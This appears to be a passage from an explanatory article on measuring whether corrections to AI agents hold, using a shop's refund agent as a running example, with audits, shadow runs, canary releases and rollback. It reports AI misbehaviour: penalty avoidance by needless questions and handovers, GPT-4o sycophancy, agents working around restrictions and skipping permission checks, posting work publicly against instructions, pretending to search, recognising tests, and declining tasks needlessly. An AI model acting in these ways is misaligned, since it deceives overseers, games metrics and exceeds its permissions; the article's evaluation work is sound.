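| The agent passes most late returns to a person | 50 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| The agent has learned the rule | 50 | 100% | 10% | 80% | 4 |

A drop in late returns doesn't affect the recurrence rate, because the rate divides errors by cases:

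$$\text{recurrence rate} = \frac{\text{in-scope cases in which the old error appears}}{\text{in-scope cases checked}}$$

The shop should find the in-scope cases using the purchase dates and faults listed in its order records. If it counts only the cases that the agent classified as late returns, it will miss the late returns that the agent failed to recognize.

An agent can still make its recurrence rate look better by avoiding decisions. If it passes 40 of the 50 late returns to a person and wrongly refunds 5 of the other 10, its recurrence rate is 5/50, or 10 per cent, the same as for an agent that decides all 50 and gets 5 wrong. The shop should therefore count handovers, requests for more information and unfinished cases, and also work out the error rate among the cases the agent decided, which is 50 per cent for the first agent and 10 per cent for the second. Cursor's Composer avoided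 penalties in much the same way by asking users needless questions.

Reviewers who have stopped objecting are harder to notice, because a careless approval looks the same in the log as a deserved one. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, but this doesn't show how many of those approvals were right. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

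The remedy is to audit a random sample of the decisions that nobody rejected. Suppose 300 late returns arrive over six months, the agent decides all of them, and reviewers rightly reject 6 refunds. An auditor then checks 98 of the other 294 decisions against the policy and finds 2 more wrong refunds. If $K$ is the number of errors that reviewers caught, $A$ the number of decisions they let through, and $k$ the number of errors in an audit of $a$ of those, the estimated recurrence rate is

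$$\hat{e} = \frac{K + A\,(k/a)}{N} = \frac{6 + 294 \times (2/98)}{300} = 4\%$$

Counting only the rejections would have given 2 per cent. The audit's estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors, and the reviewers could have missed as many as about 20 wrong refunds. The auditor should decide each case before seeing what the agent did, since someone who sees a plausible decision first may agree with it.

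### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the audit finds no recurrence at all. If the true recurrence rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to the statistician Hanley. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

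To show with 95 per cent confidence that the recurrence rate is below 1 per cent, the shop needs about 300 late returns in which the error does not recur. Late returns make up only 0.5 per cent of its decisions, so the agent has to make far more than 300 decisions to encounter that many.

| Clean late returns | Upper bound on the recurrence rate | Total decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 10,000 |
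| 100 | 3% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600,000 |

At 10,000 decisions a month, the shop takes six months to reach 300 late returns. A search of the order records can find them, so the auditor only has to read those 300. If the error recurred once among them, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent, and the shop would need around 475 cases in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

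The bound also assumes that the auditor catches every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly harm was looked for. If the shop's auditor caught only 44 per cent of errors, as the experts in the *EduPanel* study did, 300 clean cases would give an upper bound of $3/(300 \times 0.44)$, or about 2.3 per cent. Similar cases also provide less evidence. If the 300 returns involved only 30 products and the agent always made the same decision for the same product, the shop would have only 30 independent cases and an upper bound of about 10 per cent.

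### Running the old and new versions together

The shop can gather some of this evidence before the new agent affects any customer. In shadow mode, the old agent keeps making the decisions while the new one receives the same cases and logs what it would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this passive, unlike an A/B test, where the new version acts for some users. The shop can have a person review each late return on which the two agents' decisions differ, then count repairs and regressions on real cases.

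*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that in repeated trials with embodied agents such as robots, shadow runs revealed an average of 25 faults per trial that isolated tests had missed. Eight of these were unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing. A shadow run can't show how customers would respond to the new agent, because they see only the old agent's replies. Once the two agents' replies differ, the rest of the conversation is no longer a fair test of the new one.

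The next stage is a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* describes as trying a change on one part of a service for a limited time, then using the results to decide whether to release it more widely. The rest of the service stays unchanged as the control. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting a condition for stopping the trial and naming someone with the authority to stop it. It also advises against letting the new version change itself during the trial, because it would no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests. For agents that can alter records, it suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be safer than live execution.

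*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a new prompt 5 to 10 per cent of the traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Even at the upper end, the shop's new agent would make only about 67 decisions, probably none of them involving a late return. Such a short release can reveal that an agent crashes or refuses everyone, but it can't show whether this correction has held.

Comparing this month with last month could also mislead the shop, because error rates change even when the model doesn't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four of the company's releases. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within a release than from one release to the next. Some of the variation within a release may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's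 instructions.

A randomised comparison avoids this problem by running both versions over the same period and assigning customers to them by chance, as T-Tech did in its seven-day test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the mix of cases may shift during the comparison. The same shift affects both groups, so the comparison stays fair, but the result may not apply to next season's cases.

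Randomisation needs many cases when the error is rare. The shop would need about 430 late returns in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in recurrence from 10 to 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Collecting both groups would take about 172,000 decisions, or 17 months of work. A shop this size would do better to check for recurrence with shadow runs and audits, and use the randomised comparison for common outcomes such as complaints and handovers.

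### A worse version that users liked

A comparison can also give a good result while measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

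The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no measurements that separate the changes' effects. In its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

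A shop that judged its agent by customer ratings could make the same mistake, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund will probably give a high rating. Comparing more customers would only make the shop more confident in the misleading result. The shop needs to audit decisions against its policy and take its reviewers' doubts seriously even when the ratings are good.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

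### Undoing one correction

The previous GPT-4o came back without any of the update's changes, including any that had been useful. Fine-tuning makes this hard to avoid. Suppose the shop trains its agent on 200 corrections and later finds that one was wrong. Each training step started from weights that the earlier steps had already changed, so engineers can't simply subtract the effect of the bad example. They have three options:

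- Reload the weights from before the run, which also discards the 199 good corrections.
- Train again without the bad example, then retest everything, because the new run may differ in other ways too.
- Train on the opposite correction, which is another update with side effects of its own.

Separate adapters would make removal easier, but the shop would need 200 of them. While it decides, it can add an instruction to the prompt or a check that blocks the wrong action. OpenAI similarly changed the system prompt first.

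A versioned graph keeps every earlier state, so an editor can restore one triple without changing the other 199 corrections. The editor still has to update any derived facts and check whether later edits relied on the withdrawn triple. For example, if someone added a holiday exception to the 30-day rule last week, removing the rule would leave the exception with no rule to modify.

Rollback has to cover the whole system, because its parts depend on one another. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording everything a released version depends on, such as its data transformations and search index, and restoring all of it together. If the shop reloads March's weights but keeps April's prompt and graph, it will run a combination that nobody has tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the log should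 record the reason for the rollback and any compensating actions, which for the shop could include payments to customers whom the agent had wrongly refused.

### When the failed version keeps running

An agent that passed every test may fail when the rules later change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with language models that repeatedly edited an agent's code to make it cheaper to run. In one example, the original program checks whether it has permission before every protected action. An edited version saves the answer and checks again only when a local version number changes, and it passes all the tests. Later, the service lets permission depend on a grant held elsewhere, which someone can revoke without changing the local number. If that happens, the edited program carries on without permission, while the original still works correctly.

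The team ran the process 48 times and archived every version. After the rules changed, they compared choosing a program by its old test scores with choosing one after running updated tests.

| Programs chosen by | Unsafe on the updated tests | Fully correct on the updated tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

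In all 22 unsafe runs, the archive already contained a correct program, but the old scores ranked an unsafe one higher. To count as fully correct, a program also had to complete the work it was allowed to do, so refusing everything didn't qualify. The last column shows that the quality of refreshed scores is limited by the quality of the tests used to produce them.

Some systems also keep a failed program in use when every proposed replacement fails. In 14 such cases, keeping the failed program never restored safety, while returning to the original always did. The original was known to be correct, but a business can't always assume that of its oldest version. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend returning only to a version that passes the current checks, and pausing if none does. At the shop, pausing would mean sending late returns to a person until a version passes.

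Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program rather than the failed one. Of 42 programs that had failed, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with only one after six rounds of editing the original. Starting from the original helped one weaker editing model most and helped others little or not at all. All of these experiments used tasks with precisely stated permissions and a correct first version, so they show how a known failure can persist, but not how often it does in business.

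### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a correction prompted by failures in use. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited access to a model that works alone for long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to reach its goal, in ways that the existing tests hadn't captured. In some cases each action looked acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access to the model.

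OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

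Most of this rests on the company's own account. Outsiders can confirm part of one incident, in which the model posted its work on a public website despite instructions to share it only internally. The post is public and later entries in the same contest cite it, which confirms that the work appeared there but not that the repair succeeded.

OpenAI made the changes together and doesn't report separate results for each, so readers can't tell whether the training, the monitor or users' closer attention made the difference. The replay mainly tested whether the safeguards would stop unwanted actions, and the model evidently still attempted some. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. The account doesn't give the number of replays or later sessions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the recurrence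 rate.

### Tests that look like tests

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to pick out the ones from tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of all six models it examined also differed to some degree between test prompts and real ones.

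A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, so its silence doesn't show that it was unaware of the test.

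To make tests resemble real use, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these transcripts as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

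Its estimates of the rates themselves were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems. Tools are especially hard to simulate because an agent's next step depends on what they return.

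The simplest precaution for the shop is to build tests from real messages and order records instead of invented customers with names like "Test User". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that an unusual task may make a model suspicious even in real use. A test that makes the model suspicious can therefore still be representative if the same tasks occur in real use.

### Corrections that are no longer needed

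An error may also not recur for reasons unrelated to the correction. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures, mostly over six weeks, by the AI agents that maintained his personal files and tools. After a fix, 39 failures had recurred and 8 had not. He marked the other 71 as unknown, most of them because fewer than seven days had passed. Even for the 8, it is uncertain whether the fix worked, because the record doesn't show how many chances each error had to recur.

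To test whether the fixes had any effect, he replayed five of the failures in copies of his files, with and without the fix, three times each. The table shows how often each failure occurred with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
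| Using forbidden punctuation in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleting unsaved work | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | No result | No result |

Only the outdated counts returned without their fix. In the run missing from that row, and in all six runs of the last test, the agent declined the task. It had read the current date from the computer's clock, concluded that old deadlines in the files were close, and followed a rule to put other work aside. Someone counting carelessly would have recorded those refusals as successes.

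The failures that didn't return are weak evidence that their fixes are unnecessary. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent, by the same calculation that gives the $3/n$ bound. The letter test removed only the automatic check and kept a written ban on the punctuation, and no run attempted the command that the block was meant to stop. Only the test about reversed decisions removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was for.

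Newer models may need less correction than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used the forbidden punctuation in 2 of 12 letters, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of another 12. The written rule about time estimates made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated badly in two of three runs both with and without it.

Unneeded fixes still cause problems. The agents' rules grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words during the study, even after a large cut, and one automatic guard repeatedly blocked harmless edits. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model made each fix necessary, setting a date to retest it, and replaying the original task without the fix after every model upgrade. His 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

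The shop could use such replays to test a new model without a reminder like "check the purchase date before deciding", and drop the reminder if the model still checks the date reliably. It should keep the 30-day limit in the graph, because even a more capable model won't have the shop's policy unless the shop supplies it.
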